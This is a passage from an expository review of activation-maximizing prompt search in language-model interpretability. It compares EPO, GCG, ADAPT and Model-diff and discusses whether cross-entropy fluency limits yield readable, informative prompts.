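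| Method | Beat the strongest corpus examples | Beat ordinary EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 96% | not applicable |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 3% |

The difference between EPO-Assist and ordinary EPO could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for its 57% runs from 47% to 66%. GPT-4o did badly alone even though it received the strongest corpus examples and an automatic description of each feature. One description was misleading because the feature mostly responded to the number "1". For another feature, the corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

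EPO's clear lead over the corpus examples may depend on the generous upper limit on cross-entropy. At that limit of 9, a token's typical probability is about 1 in 8,100, compared with 1 in 400 at Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6. The limits are not directly comparable because the two studies used different models and lengths of text, but people would rarely write text near the higher one.

To check that cross-entropy measures fluency, Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences. Sentences with lower cross-entropy got higher ratings, and the two measures ranked the sentences in nearly the same order (correlation 0.94). The sentences came from four methods, and a high correlation would be easier to get if those methods differed greatly in fluency.

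A search can also succeed in ways the researchers did not intend. In a separate task, EPO rewrote one sentence of a short story to make the model predict a particular word. In one story, experts judged a healthcare plan, and the target word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely as a skin condition. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself. Such shortcuts may still be informative by showing that a feature responds to a word rather than to its meaning.

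### Does a fluency penalty make text easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty improves GCG. They doubted that gibberish is a problem in itself, partly because the search already targets a specific feature. Larger penalties lowered activations, which is evidence against the idea that a penalty helps the search avoid poor local maxima.

Three people then rated prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). The prompts came from GCG without a penalty, GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT, a method developed by Cardoso and colleagues. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Without it, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.65), and prompts that activated a feature more than any dataset example were mostly interpretable despite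 being gibberish.

This differs from DGN-AM, the image generator method, where activation and recognizability were unrelated. This may be because a word remains readable among unrelated tokens, whereas noise spread over an image can obscure everything else.

The test was fairly lenient, however. The raters saw an explanation of the feature and its strongest dataset examples, so they only had to recognize a known pattern, not discover it or predict the feature's response to new text. The top rating required a match with the dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed something new could not receive it. One of the three raters was one of the paper's authors.

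ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG. ADAPT builds its starting prompts from tokens that the language model considers likely, then improves them by swapping in tokens chosen using gradients and other tokens the model considers likely. It also adds a fluency penalty late in the search. Realism may have helped through the starting prompts and the choice of swaps. But ADAPT also explores several groups of prompts separately and reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of 486 features, so a better search could also explain the ratings.

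### How many strings are readable?

A search result doesn't show what share of all possible strings is readable. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹⁷ strings of 25 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of them can have a low cross-entropy. If a string of n tokens has a cross-entropy of at most z nats per token, the model gives it a probability of at least e^(−nz). The probabilities of all n-token strings add up to 1, so at most e^(nz) strings can qualify. For n = 25 and z = 4, the limit is about 10⁴³ strings, or one in 10⁷⁴.

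Gibberish can therefore dominate a neuron's unrestricted inverse set even if the neuron responds to something simple. Suppose a neuron responds only when the last token is "example". The other 24 tokens can be anything, so nearly all the strings that activate it are gibberish followed by "example". The gibberish doesn't affect the neuron's activation, so it is not a hidden signal.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, adapted the counting method from the digit experiments to text. They sampled strings according to a language model's cross-entropy loss rather than a neuron's activation. Their results therefore show how well low loss identifies readable text, but not what share of the strings that activate a neuron are readable.

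They divided the losses into bins 0.1 wide, estimated the relative number of strings ρ(z) in each, and had people rate a sample from each bin for readability. If r(z) is the average rating in a bin, from 0 to 1, then the precision for all strings with a loss up to λ (here a cut-off rather than a penalty) is

Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over bins with z ≤ λ.

For example, if one bin has 1,000 strings with an average rating of 0.9, and the next has 12,000 with an average of 0.5, the precision is (900 + 6,000) / 13,000, or 53%, which is close to the larger bin's average because that bin holds most of the strings. Liu and colleagues checked the method on a small model of eight-digit sequences, where they could count all 100 million inputs, and the estimates were very close to the true values.

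They then applied it to two sizes of GPT-2 and two versions of Llama, a more recent family of models:

| Models | Tokens | Losses rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 2 to 4 | High precision |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 4 to 5 | Low precision |
| Llama 1 and Llama 2 (7B) | 25 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Llama 1 more precise than Llama 2 |

The GPT-2 results do not isolate the effect of length, because the longer strings also had higher losses. Length probably matters as well, since a longer string has more places where it can become unreadable. If each stretch of 25 tokens were readable 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four stretches of a 100-token string would be readable only 41% of the time.

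Lowering the loss further does not solve the problem, because the text becomes repetitive. GPT-2 small's 25-token strings mostly repeated phrases such as "grocery stores" when the loss was below about 2, and 100-token strings showed similar repetition at around 2.7. After a phrase has occurred several times, the model predicts the next repetition with near certainty, so each one adds little to the loss. The most probable text is therefore not typical, just as 1,000 heads in a row is the most probable sequence for a coin slightly biased towards heads, but not a typical one.

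*Model-diff* compares two language models by counting strings whose losses fall within a fairly low range. The range is chosen to exclude most strings, which are random, and those with the very lowest losses, which are repetitive.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a single neuron when they tested a class output. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts, and it reached 91% accuracy. Strings that gave its positive output a score of 7 were lists of unrelated words, but they included positive ones such as "dazzling", "refreshing" and "vivid". Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied mainly on such keywords rather than on grammar. The published examples may exaggerate how consistent the pattern is, since all five of the longer strings contain "dazzling textual" near the beginning, which suggests that the sampler had moved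 only a short distance between them.

### Is fluency the right constraint?

A language model that scores fluency plays much the same role as an image generator, so it raises the same question about where the realism comes from. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models produced prompts that were easier to understand. If the neuron stays the same, that difference must come from the scorer. In their main experiments, Pythia-12B was both the scorer and the model under study, so the prompts could also reflect the kind of text it generally produces.

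In Graham and colleagues' story task, the results of EPO-Assist depended on the helper model. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the average cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38, but it also lowered the average improvement in the target word's score, relative to the original word's, from 2.18 to 1.71. The smaller model's edits favored fluency, while GPT-4o's stayed closer to the prompts that EPO had found.

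We can check what the scorer or helper has added more easily in text than in an image, because we can replace one token at a time. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 alternatives at each position and measured how far the activation fell. One neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on the tokens near the end of its prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier context. If replacing a word has no effect on the activation, the word may be there only to make the prompt fluent. But a word can also seem unimportant because another word in the prompt has the same effect, so it helps to also replace several words at once.

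Graham and colleagues argue that fluent text is more likely to occur in real use and to reveal general patterns. This is a good reason to look for fluent text, but low cross-entropy is an imperfect test for it. Their accepted cross-entropy range of 3 to 9 excluded 208 of 1,011 real corpus examples and more than half of GPT-4o's sentences. Many of GPT-4o's sentences may have been too predictable rather than too strange. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy favours generic and repetitive text and depends on the model used to calculate it. *Model-diff* gives the hypothetical example of "i=i+1", which would be likely under a model trained on code but unlikely under one trained on mathematics, because it is false as an equation.

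Real inputs also include tables, web addresses and typing errors. The prompt with "(For exampl," activated Pythia's neuron more strongly than the fluent "so for example", but a limit of 6 would exclude it. Someone could easily make that typing error, so excluding the prompt would hide a response that might occur in ordinary use.

An average can also let strange text through. Suppose we replace one token in a prompt with a cross-entropy of 3.7 with another that the model gives a probability of one in a million. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the average rises by about 0.8 in a 12-token prompt but by only 0.1 in a 100-token one. A limit on average cross-entropy could therefore exclude a short message for an ordinary misspelling and accept a long document that contains a meaningless string. Comparing each prompt with real text of the same kind and length would reduce wrongful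 exclusions, and limiting the cross-entropy of short stretches as well as the whole prompt would reduce wrongful acceptances.
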